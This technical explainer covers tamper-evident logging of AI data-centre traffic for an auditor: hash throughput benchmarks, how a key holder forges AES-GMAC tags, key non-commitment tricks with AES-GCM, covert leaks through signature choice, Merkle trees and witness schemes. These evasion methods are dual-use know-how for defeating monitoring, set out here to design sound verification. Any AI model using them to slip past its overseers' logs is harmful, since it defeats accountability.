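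According to *Succinctly-Committing Authenticated Encryption* (Bellare and Hoang, 2024), encryption that also has to work as a commitment normally needs 256 bits of length to provide 128 bits of security, because an attacker can search for collisions. The same arithmetic applies to a traffic log. With a 256-bit hash, the search would take the Bitcoin chip about 8 × 10¹⁷ months.

A long output is no protection if an attacker can exploit the function's structure. CRC32, a checksum for catching transmission errors, has such a structure. Amodo constructed two payment messages, one for 1,000 and one for 9,000, and gave them the same CRC32 checksum by changing six characters of padding.

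### What the hardware can keep up with

Amodo's benchmark compared BLAKE3, an ordinary cryptographic hash function, with two faster functions that need a secret key, SipHash and AES-GMAC. It ran on a Dell server with 128 gigabytes of memory and a 32-core AMD EPYC processor that can run 64 threads at once. The first test hashed data already in memory. With all 64 threads, the 128-bit version of SipHash-1-3, a variant with few mixing steps, exceeded 400 gigabits a second at every input size. BLAKE3 did so only with inputs above about 4 kilobytes.

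Amodo then sent real frames from a second machine over a 400-gigabit link. The server received them, removed the headers and hashed each payload separately. The table shows whether each function kept up with the incoming traffic.

| Frame size | SipHash | AES-GMAC | BLAKE3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 and 128 bytes | No | No | No |
| 512 bytes | No, but closer | No, but closer | No |
| 1,500 bytes | Yes, with 48 threads | Yes, with 63 threads | No |
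| 4,096 bytes | Yes, with 32 threads | Yes, with 16 threads | No |
| 9,000 bytes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With 64-byte frames, even the machine generating the traffic could not fill the link. Handling each frame took more work than hashing it, and using more than 32 threads made performance worse because pairs of threads had to share a core. Amodo suggests that a server with 64 cores might cope with 512-byte frames. A chatbot's one-token messages are about 200 bytes, which is in the range where no hash function kept up. This matters less at the edge of a data centre than the table suggests, because Cankaya estimates that a pod of 256 chips sends less than one gigabit of these messages per second.

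BLAKE3 performed poorly partly because Amodo hashed every frame separately. The function is designed for large inputs, and its fixed start-up time is long relative to the time needed to hash a short frame. A group of 150 one-token messages holds about 30 kilobytes, well above the size at which BLAKE3 reached full speed in memory. Hashing messages in groups could therefore remove much of its disadvantage, although the server would still have to receive every frame separately.

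A smaller device would be more practical than a server on every link, so Amodo also tried Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor. None of the functions reached 400 gigabits a second on its 16 cores. The card's dedicated AES-GMAC circuit levelled off at about 162 gigabits a second whatever the frame size. The circuit was fast enough, but the memory could not keep up with moving each frame to it and back. Nvidia advertises the full 400 gigabits for a mode that handles frames as they pass through the card, but that mode only reports whether a frame's existing tag is valid, without giving software the tag. It also includes a sequence number in the calculation, so identical frames get different tags. Amodo concluded that the card was unsuitable.

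FPGAs look more promising in theory. Cankaya and colleagues cite a design for SHA-3, a standard hash function with a 256-bit output, that handles about 34 gigabits a second in one small block of circuits. Twelve such blocks would handle about 410 gigabits a second and use roughly 13 per cent of an FPGA that costs around $4,000. With the circuits that separate headers from payloads, the total stays under 25 per cent. The estimate assumes the blocks can work in parallel. SHA-3 processes its input in sequence, so the tap would have to give each block a different hashing group, or a different chunk of one group, and buffer the traffic in the meantime. Nobody has tested the complete arrangement as a tap, but if the estimate is right, speed is not a good reason to choose a weaker function.

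### Fast functions and the holder of the key

SipHash and AES-GMAC are message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC computes a short tag from a message and a secret key, and a recipient with the same key can check that the message came from someone who has the key. Amodo sees this as an advantage for a log, because if only the auditor's device has the key, a valid tag must have come from that device.

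The operator needs the key to recompute the MAC tags and check that the device is not leaking the operator's secrets. Ordinary MAC security assumes that the attacker does not have the key, but in a log the operator is also the suspected attacker.

With AES-GMAC, someone who knows the key can forge a record almost for free. *COD-ssi* (2026), a paper on digital credentials, describes the polynomial on which the tag is based. GMAC cuts the data into 16-byte blocks $A_1, \dots, A_m$ and computes

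$$T = A_1H^{m+1} + A_2H^{m} + \dots + A_mH^2 + LH + E$$

Here $H$ is a secret value derived from the key, $L$ encodes the length, and $E$ is a mask derived from the key and a nonce, a number that the sender may use only once. Addition and multiplication follow special rules for 128-bit blocks, under which adding a value to itself gives zero. Suppose the operator wants to change the first block by some amount $d$. It also adds $dH$ to the second block. The changes to the tag are then

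$$dH^{m+1} + (dH)H^{m} = 0$$

and the tag stays the same. The operator can rewrite as much of a message as it likes and repair the tag with a single block. That block must contain whatever the calculation requires, which might look odd in the middle of a chatbot's answer. But messages often carry random identifiers, and the operator could spread the correction over the free bits of several of them. No search is necessary, and the operator can do this years later, once it knows which tag the auditor has challenged. Against anyone with the key, AES-GMAC is about as weak as CRC32.

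Keeping the key from the operator would not necessarily help. Amodo wants identical inputs to give identical hashes, and GMAC does this only if the device reuses its nonce. *A Note on the Influence of a Zero Length Nonce on GCM* (Shen, 2026) cites Joux's finding that reusing a nonce exposes part of the secret key. An operator with two messages and their tags could add the tags, which cancels the masks, and solve the remaining equation for $H$. Shen shows that a nonce of zero length exposes $H$ after a single encryption, and that anyone who has $H$ can forge any message. GMAC's security claims assume proper nonces and a secret key, so these attacks do not contradict them.

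Bhaumik, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *The Committing Security of MACs with Applications to Generic Composition*, examined standard MACs for this kind of weakness. They tested whether an attacker could find two different keys, each with a message, that give the same tag; find any two different combinations of inputs that give the same tag; or find a key and message that produce a given tag. GMAC and most of the other standard MACs failed all three tests. HMAC, which is built from an ordinary hash function, passed all three as long as its keys had a fixed length. Research on this is recent, and Mandal, Nandi and Sinha (2026), in *Committing Security of BBB Secure MACs*, attribute the interest partly to abuse reports in encrypted messaging, where a moderator has to know that the reported message is the one the sender wrote.

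Bhaumik and colleagues did not include SipHash in their comparison. Even if SipHash has no structural weakness, its 128-bit tags are still open to the search described above, which would take a key holder weeks or months. Amodo's fastest version also has fewer mixing steps than the more conservative SipHash-2-4. Until someone shows that SipHash is binding against a key holder, it is a poor choice for evidence.

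Using a short-lived key would not make the fast functions suitable for commitments. If the auditor revealed each day's key the next morning, the operator could check that day's tags, but it would also have the key for the rest of the period in which the auditor may challenge the record. The operator would need to commit to its data by some other means, such as an ordinary hash, before the key was revealed, and the fast tag would add little. In a log meant to last for years, the commitment has to remain binding after every key is known. SHA-256, SHA-3 and BLAKE3 meet this requirement without a key. The signatures in Cankaya's system design already give the advantage that Amodo sees in a key, and they let the operator recompute the hashes.

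### Guessing what was hashed

An unkeyed hash can fail to hide the data. Suppose a chatbot sends one token per frame, inside a standard template, and the tap hashes each frame separately. A language model typically has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. The auditor can put each token into the template, hash the results and store the hashes in a table of about 6.4 megabytes. The auditor can then look up every logged hash in the table and read the whole answer.

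Cankaya and colleagues calculate how many tokens a hash must cover to prevent this. Their Bitcoin chip can make 5.2 × 10²⁰ guesses a month. If every sequence of tokens were possible, it could search all sequences of length

$$\log_{200{,}000}(5.2\times10^{20}) \approx 3.9$$

A thousand chips would raise this only to 4.5 tokens. Real text is easier to guess because only some words make sense after the ones before. If 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step, one chip can search almost seven tokens in a month. The paper recommends putting at least ten tokens in each message, or covering about 100 frames with one hash. With ten tokens and 1,000 options for each, one chip would need about 160 million years to complete the search.

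However, the figure of 1,000 options is an assumption, and it may overstate how hard messages are to guess, because an auditor could use a language model to try the most likely words first. If that left ten serious candidates at each step, one chip could search about 20 tokens in a month and would find a ten-token message immediately. Groups of 100 frames would still leave an enormous margin of safety against guessing. They also take less storage, so they serve both the operator's interest in secrecy and the auditor's interest in a small log.

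Even a large group does not protect data that the auditor can guess as a whole. If the auditor already has a copy of a document and wants to know whether it crossed the link, one guess may be enough. One guess may also be enough for standard status messages between machines. On a busy link, other customers' frames in the same group make such a guess much harder, but when traffic is light, a group may hold only one predictable exchange. Two-stage hashing also weakens the protection if the auditor sees the chunk hashes, because the auditor can then guess each small chunk separately. The operator should show the chunk hashes only inside the evaluation environment.

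Unpredictable fields in the messages also make guessing harder. Cankaya and colleagues note that guessing may not be a problem while each response carries metadata that the auditor doesn't know. A time stamp in whole seconds adds very little difficulty, because the auditor knows when the hash arrived. A long random identifier makes guessing much harder, but an operator could also use it to send out hidden data, so rules against hidden signals may require its removal. Future templates might drop such fields anyway to save storage.

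The most dependable remedy is to add a secret random value to each group before hashing. With 256 random bits, the auditor cannot test a guess even if it knows all of the original data. The tap needs the value to compute the hash, and the operator needs it to check the hash and answer a challenge. The evaluation environment receives it when the operator opens the group. The tap must not reveal the value to the auditor, even if the tap is the auditor's own device.

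If the tap could choose the value freely, it could leak the operator's secrets to the auditor. It would try values until the first byte of the hash matched a byte of a secret, which would take about 256 attempts, and the hash would still be correct. An operator with the same freedom could use the value as the meaningless field in a collision search, which is practical against a 128-bit hash but infeasible against a 256-bit one. To keep either side from adjusting individual values, the operator could commit to one secret seed at the start and derive each group's value from the seed and the group's number by a published rule. HMAC would suit this well, with a fixed-length key that the tap and the operator share. The operator would have to guard the seed for as long as the log mattered, because no group could be opened if the seed were lost, and a leak would make guessing possible again.

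### Traffic that is already encrypted

Some links carry ciphertext, which is encrypted data that is unreadable without a key. Cankaya writes in his note that providers usually remove the customer's encryption before traffic reaches the data centre, so it often arrives readable. In the later paper, he and his colleagues instead assume that it arrives encrypted, and therefore place the tap after the point of decryption. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the data centre, the tap hashes ciphertext.

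Hashing the ciphertext prevents an auditor without the key from guessing the message, because the auditor cannot predict the ciphertext of even the simplest one. But the hash then commits the operator only to a string of apparently random bits. To show what the bits mean, the operator needs the session key, the temporary key that the two ends of the connection used. Software normally discards session keys when a connection closes, but Cankaya and colleagues would have the operator store them with the readable records and give them to the evaluation environment after the session ends. An operator who has lost a key can still produce the right ciphertext but cannot connect it to any declared work.

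The usual encryption methods also do not guarantee that a message decrypts correctly under only one key, so a hash of the ciphertext may not fix its meaning. *COD-ssi* describes AES-GCM as the predominant choice, widespread in TLS 1.3, which protects web traffic, and in IPsec, which protects network links. Bhaumik and colleagues list it among the vulnerable methods, along with AES-GCM-SIV, ChaCha20-Poly1305 and OCB3. AES-GCM detects a wrong key with the same kind of tag as GMAC. An operator can pick two keys, write nearly all of a ciphertext, and solve one equation for the last free block so that the tag is valid under both keys. It could then give the first key to its outside partner and the second to the evaluation environment, and the ciphertext would match the logged hash in both cases.

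The operator could not freely choose the contents of both versions. AES-GCM combines each block of text with a stream of bits that depends on the key, so choosing a block's contents under one key fixes its contents under the other. The innocent version is therefore mostly noise wherever the smuggled one is meaningful. A false chatbot answer would be full of gibberish and would fail a replay. The trick works better with images and other files whose formats allow sections that programs ignore, and these are also harder to check by replay. It would be more difficult if the evaluation environment checked for large unexplained sections.

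It would be better to commit to the key as well. Bellare, Hoang and Wu, in *The Landscape of Committing Authenticated Encryption*, define the goal as a ciphertext that is itself a commitment to the key, and possibly to all the other inputs. Bhaumik and colleagues report that existing methods need only small changes to commit to the key, while committing to everything usually requires an extra hash. For 128-bit security, the usual schemes add 32 bytes to each message, compared with 16 for ordinary AES-GCM. The extra 16 bytes are about 8 per cent of a 200-byte chatbot message.

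Where the operator cannot change the encryption, the log may contain other evidence of the key. In TLS 1.3, the two ends normally derive their session keys from values exchanged when the connection opens. If those values also crossed the tapped link, the operator can save the secret behind its own value, and the evaluation environment can use it to derive the key again and reject a substitute. If the operator distributes keys in some other way, it could log a hash of each key before using it. An operator who can pick keys freely could also use them to send hidden messages, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the operator and the auditor might generate the keys jointly.

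None of this works if the operator never has the key. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps its contents secret even from the machine's owner. If this environment creates a session key and later deletes it, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can recover the key, and the logged traffic stays unreadable. Nvidia is moving towards encrypting the connections between its chips in this way, although Cankaya thinks it won't be able to do so with little overhead until at least its Rubin generation. Google's, Amazon's and AMD's AI chips do not encrypt those connections. For links that are protected this way, Cankaya suggests that the parties could either agree to leave the tapped links unencrypted, which gives up some protection against the operator, or put an active tap in the middle of the encrypted connection, which would be more complicated and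 probably slower.

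## Linking the commitments into an append-only log

In Cankaya's design, the operator and the auditor both store every hash a tap produces. A plain list may be all they need, because the operator cannot change a hash undetected when the auditor has its own copy.

Such a list would be long but affordable. Cankaya and colleagues use a 100,000-chip cluster as an example. In the worst case, with a separate hash for every frame, the hashes would use about half the capacity of a 100-gigabit fibre and add up to 200 petabytes in a year. At the paper's price of €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, the drives to store them would cost about €3.6 million. If each hash covered 100 frames, the drives would cost about €36,000.

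Suppose the two copies differ, and the auditor's list is one hash shorter than the operator's. The auditor suspects the operator of withholding the hash, and the operator says the auditor must have deleted it. Either could be true, because the hashes pass through equipment that the operator controls on their way to the auditor. The tap can monitor that equipment's output and detect a loss, but Cankaya lists securely raising an alarm from the tap as an open problem. A third country that joined the agreement two years later would find two different lists and have no way to tell which was correct.

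A log head is a signed value that fixes the whole content of a log at one moment. If the tap regularly signs a head, the auditor can recompute it from its own list of hashes, and the result won't match if a hash is missing. The auditor could also leave the hashes with the operator and keep only the heads. A head with a 32-byte hash, an 8-byte count of entries and a 64-byte signature takes 104 bytes, so one head a second would take 3.3 gigabytes a year.

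Cankaya suggests that taps might sign heads of this kind, but only in a question to readers. The methods for computing a head come from digital time-stamping, computer forensics and web security.

### Hash chains

The simplest method is a hash chain. Each link is the hash of the previous link joined to the new entry:

$$\ell_0 = 0, \qquad \ell_j = H(\ell_{j-1} \,\|\, e_j)$$

Here $e_j$ is the entry, which in a traffic log is a hash from the tap, and $\|$ means concatenation. The latest link is the head. If anyone changes, removes or reorders an entry, every later link changes.

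In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Haber and Stornetta wanted to stop people from back-dating or forward-dating documents, even if the time-stamping service helped them. The company Surety has used their ideas since 1995 and publishes its current hash in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). To insert a document into an earlier week, Surety would have to change every later link and every surviving copy of the newspaper.

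*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) gives a proof that two different lists cannot end in the same link unless someone has found two inputs with the same hash. For lists of equal length, the proof traces both chains back from the shared link to the last point where the inputs differ. Those inputs have the same hash, so they are a collision. The proof has a gap for lists of unequal length. If the shorter list is identical to the end of the longer one, tracing back reaches the start of the shorter list without finding a collision. The longer chain must then have passed through the all-zero starting value. Nobody knows how to make SHA-256 produce that value, but the proof has to assume that doing so is infeasible. Including the number of entries in the head rules out this case.

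Kao calls this property non-equivocation. It does not stop a dishonest party from giving each auditor a different head, a fraud known as a split view.

Checking one entry in a chain can take a lot of data, because the auditor needs every later entry to connect it to the head. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, put this at about 800 megabytes for a random entry in a log of 80 million. For a year of logs from the worst-case cluster, the average would be 100 petabytes. An auditor who keeps one link from every second needs only the entries from the same second as the one being checked, which is 64 megabytes if each hash covers 100 frames. That is manageable for an occasional check, but 3,200 challenges would need about 205 gigabytes.

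### Forward-secure logs

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, were concerned with an attacker who captures the logging machine. Their method prevents the attacker from reading earlier entries, or changing or destroying them unnoticed. The machine tags each entry with a message authentication code under a secret key, derives the next key with a one-way function, and erases the old one:

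$$K_{j+1} = H(K_j)$$

An attacker who breaks in after entry 1,000 finds only the current key and cannot reverse the function to recover earlier keys. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named this property forward integrity.

This method suits a company that trusts its own log server until someone hacks it. As Crosby and Wallach point out, it doesn't protect entries made after the machine is compromised. A cluster's operator may be dishonest from the first day. As with any message authentication code, anyone who can check the tags can also forge them, in this case for the first key and every later one.

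Versions with public-key signatures avoid this. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) lists two, and both need a signature for every entry and a check that runs through the log in order. These requirements are unattractive at millions of entries a second. Changing keys is more useful for the log heads, which the tap signs far less often.

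### An eight-entry tree

A Merkle tree commits to a list as securely as a hash chain does, but makes single entries quick to check. In a log with eight entries, the bottom row of the tree contains the hash of each entry, $h_1$ to $h_8$. Each hash in the next row covers two neighbours, so $h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)$, and likewise for $h_{34}$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$. The row above has two hashes, $h_{1-4}$ and $h_{5-8}$. Joining and hashing those gives the root, $R$, which goes into the log head.

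Suppose an auditor who holds only the head challenges entry 6. The operator supplies the entry and an inclusion proof, which here consists of three hashes: $h_5$, $h_{78}$ and $h_{1-4}$. The auditor hashes the entry to get $h_6$ and works upwards:

$$h_{56} = H(h_5 \,\|\, h_6)$$
$$h_{5-8} = H(h_{56} \,\|\, h_{78})$$
$$R = H(h_{1-4} \,\|\, h_{5-8})$$

If the last result equals the root in the head, entry 6 is genuine. The operator could pass this check with a different entry only by finding a hash collision along the path. It also cannot present entry 5 as entry 6, because the position determines whether each supplied hash goes on the left or the right.

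A proof reveals a little about neighbouring entries. The auditor receives $h_5$ and could test guesses about the traffic behind entry 5 against it. This adds nothing if the auditor already has every hash from the tap. If it holds only heads, it still sees far fewer hashes than it would from the tap, so the log is more private overall. In either case, the secret random value in each hashing group protects the neighbouring entries against such guesses.

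The first row and the rows above it need different hashing rules, or a cheat could present the two hashes beneath an upper node as a log entry. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses the Certificate Transparency format, which puts a zero byte in front of every entry before hashing it. Designers must also specify how to handle an unpaired hash at the end of a row. Yağız and colleagues move it up unchanged, while some programs pair it with a copy of itself. With copying, a seven-entry log has the same root as an eight-entry log whose last entry repeats the seventh, so the head would again need a count.

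### Checking that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof connects an entry to only one head. A dishonest operator that builds the log could sign a head on Monday, then rewrite an old entry and sign a new head on Tuesday, and every inclusion proof against Tuesday's head would still verify. Crosby and Wallach designed their history tree to expose such changes. It is a Merkle tree that can grow, and the log's keeper can reconstruct any earlier version by leaving out the later entries.

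Suppose the auditor has a head from when the log held six entries and another from when it held eight. The six-entry root was

$$R_6 = H(h_{1-4} \,\|\, h_{56})$$

To show that nothing has changed, the operator sends a consistency proof with three hashes, $h_{1-4}$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$. The auditor first combines $h_{1-4}$ and $h_{56}$ and checks that the result is $R_6$. Then it computes

$$R_8 = H(h_{1-4} \,\|\, H(h_{56} \,\|\, h_{78}))$$

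and compares this with the root in the new head. If the operator had altered entry 2 in the meantime, the new tree would contain a different $h_{1-4}$. The old value would fail against the new head, and the new value would fail against the old one.

The auditor has now confirmed that all six old entries are in place without seeing any of them. It can discard the old head unless it has another use for it. A newcomer can start with the current head, or any earlier head it trusts, and ask for consistency proofs from then on. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) describes a certificate system in which outside parties run this check before they countersign each new head, as witnesses usually do.

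These checks work only if someone performs them. Crosby and Wallach stress that a dishonest keeper can tamper with entries fixed only by a particular head if it knows nobody will audit that head. Their design assumes at least one auditor is incorruptible.

### Mountain ranges

A tap needs to store only a few hashes from the tree to add new entries. With seven entries, it stores three: $h_{1-4}$ for the first four, $h_{56}$ for the next two, and $h_7$ for the last. Each hash is the peak of a complete small tree, and engineers call the row of peaks a Merkle mountain range. When entry 8 arrives, the tap joins $h_7$ and $h_8$ into $h_{78}$, joins that to $h_{56}$, and joins the result to $h_{1-4}$, leaving a single peak. This works like carrying digits when adding one to a binary number.

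*Think Global, Act Local* (2020) uses "history tree" and "Merkle mountain range" for the same structure, and notes that a complete subtree does not change as new entries arrive. A tap can therefore discard everything below the peaks, which are the roots of the complete subtrees. Even after a year at 200 million entries a second, it would have at most 53 peaks, or 1.7 kilobytes, which fits easily in an FPGA's memory.

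The table compares the costs for a year of that log, which would contain 6.3 × 10¹⁵ entries.

| Structure | What a check can expose | Data needed to check one random entry | What the tap must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | A difference between two parties' copies | The entry in each copy | Nothing |
| Hash chain | Any change before the head | About 100 petabytes, or 6.4 gigabytes with a saved link every second | One hash |
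| Forward-secure tags | Changes to entries made before a break-in | The entry, its tag and the first key, after deriving every key in between | One key |
| History tree or mountain range | Any change before the head | 1.7 kilobytes | Up to 53 hashes |

*The Merkle Mountain Belt* (2025) describes a newer structure in which a consistency proof grows with the number of new entries, not the total number. This would shorten proofs for an auditor who checks a very old log every few seconds. The benefit would be small for a daily check of the cluster, because a day adds 1.7 × 10¹³ entries, and a tree of that size already has 44 levels.

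### From eight entries to a year of traffic

An inclusion proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree. For $n$ entries, that is

$$\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

A tree with 6.3 × 10¹⁵ entries has 53 levels, so a proof takes 1,696 bytes. Covering 100 frames with each hash would cut the number of entries by a factor of 100 but remove only seven levels. The 3,200 proofs for a large audit would then total less than five megabytes.

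The size of a proof can depend as much on how software stores it as on the size of the log. Zhang's proofs for a log of 10,000 entries took 448 bytes, exactly 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. Yağız and colleagues also needed 14 hashes for a log of that size, but their proofs averaged 1,006 bytes.

The operator must be able to produce these proofs, but storing the whole tree would double the space its hashes take up. It can avoid most of this increase by leaving out the lowest levels and storing only hashes that cover at least 1,024 entries. The tree then adds about 0.2 per cent, and each proof requires rehashing 1,024 entries, which takes an ordinary computer a few milliseconds at most.

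Published tests ran much more slowly than a cluster would require. The worst-case cluster would produce 2 million entries a second if it logged frames in groups of 100, and 200 million if it logged each frame separately. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when they moved the signing elsewhere. Yağız and colleagues reached more than 130,000 a second on a workstation with artificial logs, after correcting an error that had made their program rebuild the whole tree for every entry. They also report detecting every altered entry. The mathematics guarantees this, so the result is only a test of their code.

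Dedicated circuits should be fast enough to build the tree, which takes about two hashes per entry, one for the entry and nearly one for joining it to the others. The SHA-3 circuit that Cankaya and colleagues cite handles 34 gigabits a second in blocks of 136 bytes, so it could hash about 31 million short inputs a second. One circuit would be ample for grouped traffic. Without grouping, the tree would need 13, about as many as hashing a full 400-gigabit link would take. This estimate uses the circuit's published speed and assumes that nothing else in the tap slows it down.

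### What goes into an entry

Each entry should contain a sequence number as well as the hash. The tap numbers its hashes 1, 2, 3 without gaps, as Zhang requires for the events in his log. A list that jumps from 7,041 to 7,043 is visibly incomplete, and an auditor who holds only heads can make a challenge by picking a random number up to the latest count. Cankaya's example of a manifest also refers to hashes by number. A counter is safer than a time stamp because the operator can predict its value exactly, so the tap cannot hide a message in it. The tap must keep the counter and its peaks when it loses power. Otherwise it could give the same number to two different hashes after a restart.

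Every entry should also have the same length. Kao's proposal is for AI systems in clinical trials, medicine and finance, where a longer record may reveal that an event involved a scan or a lengthy clinical note. Kao replaces each record with a fixed number of equal-sized fields, which can cover the piece of work, its inputs and outputs, the environment where it ran, and a link to the rest of the log. A signature covers all the fields.

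A tap's hashes have a fixed length, so this idea would be more useful for the operator's own records, such as the manifest. But Kao's construction hashes each field's contents directly, so predictable fields, such as a model's name, would need secret random values too.

### Putting a time on an entry

The tap sends no timestamps, so the operator and the auditor both record when each hash or head arrives. Suppose one head arrives at 14:00:00 with a count of 10 million, and the next a second later with a count of 12 million. Entry 11 million must have joined the log in that second. The auditor cannot place it more precisely from the heads alone, but a second is short compared with the hours or days that a forbidden job might take.

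Hashes arrive slightly late because the operator's equipment delays them to erase signals hidden in their timing. An operator might lengthen the delay, for example to make work done at night look as if it was done in the morning. It could not alter the hashes while it held them, because the tap had already fixed them. An agreement would still need to set a maximum delay, after which the auditor would treat a missing hash as a fault.

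Someone who joins later did not see the earlier log heads arrive and has to rely on other parties' records of when they did. If the operator and the auditor recorded the same times, their agreement is good evidence, since they are adversaries. If not, the person needs an outside record, such as a receipt from a time-stamping service or a hash published in a newspaper.

### Combining many taps

A large cluster would have many taps. Cankaya's estimate for the edge of a 200,000-chip data centre includes about 150 FPGAs. Merging their hashes into one list would require a central machine to decide the order. Zhang's system similarly uses a single component to commit every event, but it handles about 400 actions a second on a personal computer. In a data centre, the central machine could become a bottleneck, and the exact order of two frames on different cables rarely matters.

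Letting each tap keep its own log would be easier. Once a second, an ordinary computer could collect the latest head from every tap and build a small hash tree over them. The root would commit to the state of all 150 logs, and the tree would add only eight hashes to each inclusion proof. The computer would not have to be trustworthy, because it could not forge the taps' signatures. It could still leave out a tap or reuse an old head, so each tap needs a permanent place in the tree and should number its heads. A tap on an idle cable would sign a new head every second with an unchanged entry count, so it could be distinguished from a failed tap.

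The same tree helps two parties find where their copies differ. They compare roots, then the two hashes beneath, and continue down the side that does not match. Even in a log with 6.3 × 10¹⁵ entries, they would reach the first disputed entry in about 53 steps.

### Signing keys

Suppose a spy working for the operator steals the tap's signing key in June. The operator can now sign false heads and, if it can also replace the tap's output, send them to the auditor as genuine. It could also invent a complete history since January for a newcomer with no earlier heads. It cannot change the April entries for an auditor who has the April heads, because that would require a hash collision, and the key doesn't help find one. The key doesn't reveal any traffic either. If the real tap keeps running, the theft may soon be discovered, since two heads with the same count and different roots prove that someone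 has misused the key.

The auditor might misuse the key as well. If the auditor supplied the tap, it may have kept a copy of the key and could sign a head over a hash that never came from the cable, then accuse the operator of being unable to produce the matching traffic. To prevent this, the operator can recompute each head from its own copy of the traffic before countersigning it, and both sides can agree that a head counts as evidence only with both signatures. If the operator refuses to countersign, both sides at least learn of the dispute the same day.

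Keys also need replacing. For a planned change, the tap can log the new public key, sign a last head with the old key, and continue the same log with the new one. If a tap breaks before it can do this, its replacement can start a new log whose first entry is the last head that both parties hold. Someone who steals the old key could try to announce their own key as the replacement, so both parties should confirm every change in person. If the tap also erases each old key, as in a forward-secure log, someone who steals the current key cannot sign heads under earlier ones.

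A dishonest tap could leak secret data through its signatures, though not through its hashes. Each hash has only one correct value, which the operator can recompute. But many signature schemes, including the widely used Ed25519, allow a huge number of valid signatures for the same message. By choosing among them, the tap could send about 250 bits in each signature to an auditor who has the tap's key. At one signature a second, this would leak about a gigabyte a year.

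If the tap signed each of 2 million hashes a second, it could leak 500 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under five hours. Cankaya's design has the tap send signed hashes but doesn't specify how many frames each hash and signature should cover. This risk of leaks is a strong reason to sign only the heads and to use a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, such as RSA with fixed padding.

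### Traffic that never entered the log

All these methods protect an entry only once the auditor has received a head that covers it. With one head a second, whoever controls the log has up to a second, plus any permitted delay, to drop or replace a new entry. If the tap builds the tree itself, only someone who has compromised the tap can do this.

The methods do not protect against entries that are false or were never logged. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client could insert garbage into their log, and that insiders may want to leave some activities unlogged. In a cluster, an operator could send its results over an untapped cable, and every inclusion and consistency proof for the remaining traffic would still succeed. The proofs would also succeed if a faulty tap skipped every thousandth frame before it assigned sequence numbers, although an operator recomputing the hashes would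 notice that.

Zhang's system aims to record every action that an AI agent takes on its owner's computer. The argument that the record is complete assumes that the logging program and the hardware are trustworthy. Someone with full administrative control of the machine could stop the program, edit the stored events and build a new tree over them. A cluster's operator has this kind of control over its own servers. Zhang leaves attackers with this control out of scope and suggests protected hardware and outside copies of the log heads as future defences.

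## What public transparency logs do and which parts a private log can use

Public transparency logs can also have missing entries. Certificate Transparency, the most widely used of them, has a solution that works in practice on the web, but it depends on an incentive that a cheating cluster operator does not have.

### How Certificate Transparency works

When a browser opens a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to the bank's web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser trusts a fixed list of authorities. Any authority on the list can issue a certificate for almost any address, so a careless or dishonest one could give a criminal a working certificate for the bank. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) reports that such certificates usually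 went unnoticed before public logging.

Authorities now submit a new certificate to several public logs before giving it to the customer. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to publish the certificate within a fixed time. The authority puts the receipts into the finished certificate, and browsers show an error page if there are too few. Under the rules Ayer outlined, Chrome and Apple required at least one receipt from a log they approved on the day of the check. They also required two to five receipts from logs they had approved when the authority issued the certificate, with the number depending on the certificate's lifetime.

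Anyone can run a monitor, a program that downloads the entries of a log. A monitor looks for certificates that a website's owner never ordered, and recomputes the root of the tree to check that it matches the log's signed head. Browser makers have stopped trusting several certificate authorities because of evidence found in the logs.

Certificate authorities log nearly all their certificates, even though they might prefer to hide their mistakes, because an unlogged certificate is almost useless. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* (2025) repeats the protocol's stated aim that browsers would eventually refuse unlogged certificates and so force the authorities to log them. *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* shows that the penalty arrives quickly. It reports finding, in a single week, 16 authorities that had made mistakes while moving to new logs. Some or all of the main browsers rejected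 their certificates, and visitors saw a warning that the connection was not private.

This pressure exists only where a browser checks. Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* explains that Chrome's rule covers authorities the browser trusts by default, but not those that organisations set up on their own. Certificates that no browser user would encounter, such as test certificates, also did not need a receipt. According to DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, Chrome's programme for authorities gave them until 15 June 2026 to start logging these certificates too. That requirement is harder to enforce because an authority can break it without producing an error page.

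### Catching a split view

Suppose a log's operator conspires with a dishonest certificate authority. The operator signs a receipt for a false bank certificate but leaves the certificate out of the log's tree. The victim's browser accepts the receipt, since browsers do not normally ask for an inclusion proof. If a researcher later obtains the certificate, the operator cannot prove that it is in the tree, and the signed receipt is evidence that the operator broke its promise to include it.

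A more careful dishonest log operator would keep two trees, showing the victim one that contains the false certificate and everyone else one that omits it. Every proof would succeed within its own tree. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots would expose this split view, but only if someone sees both.

A witness makes that unnecessary. It remembers the last head it countersigned and refuses to sign a new one without a consistency proof from the old. If readers accept only heads with enough countersignatures, a victim's private tree is useless unless witnesses help with the fraud. With $n$ witnesses and a rule that requires $k$ signatures, two conflicting heads can both qualify only if at least

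$$2k-n$$

witnesses sign both. With seven witnesses and five required signatures, three would have to cheat, and the log could still run with any two of them offline. Requiring only three signatures out of seven would give no protection, because two separate groups of honest witnesses could each approve a different history. Browsers still accept receipts without countersignatures, and witnesses are more common in newer systems such as Sigsum, a public log for signed software and other files.

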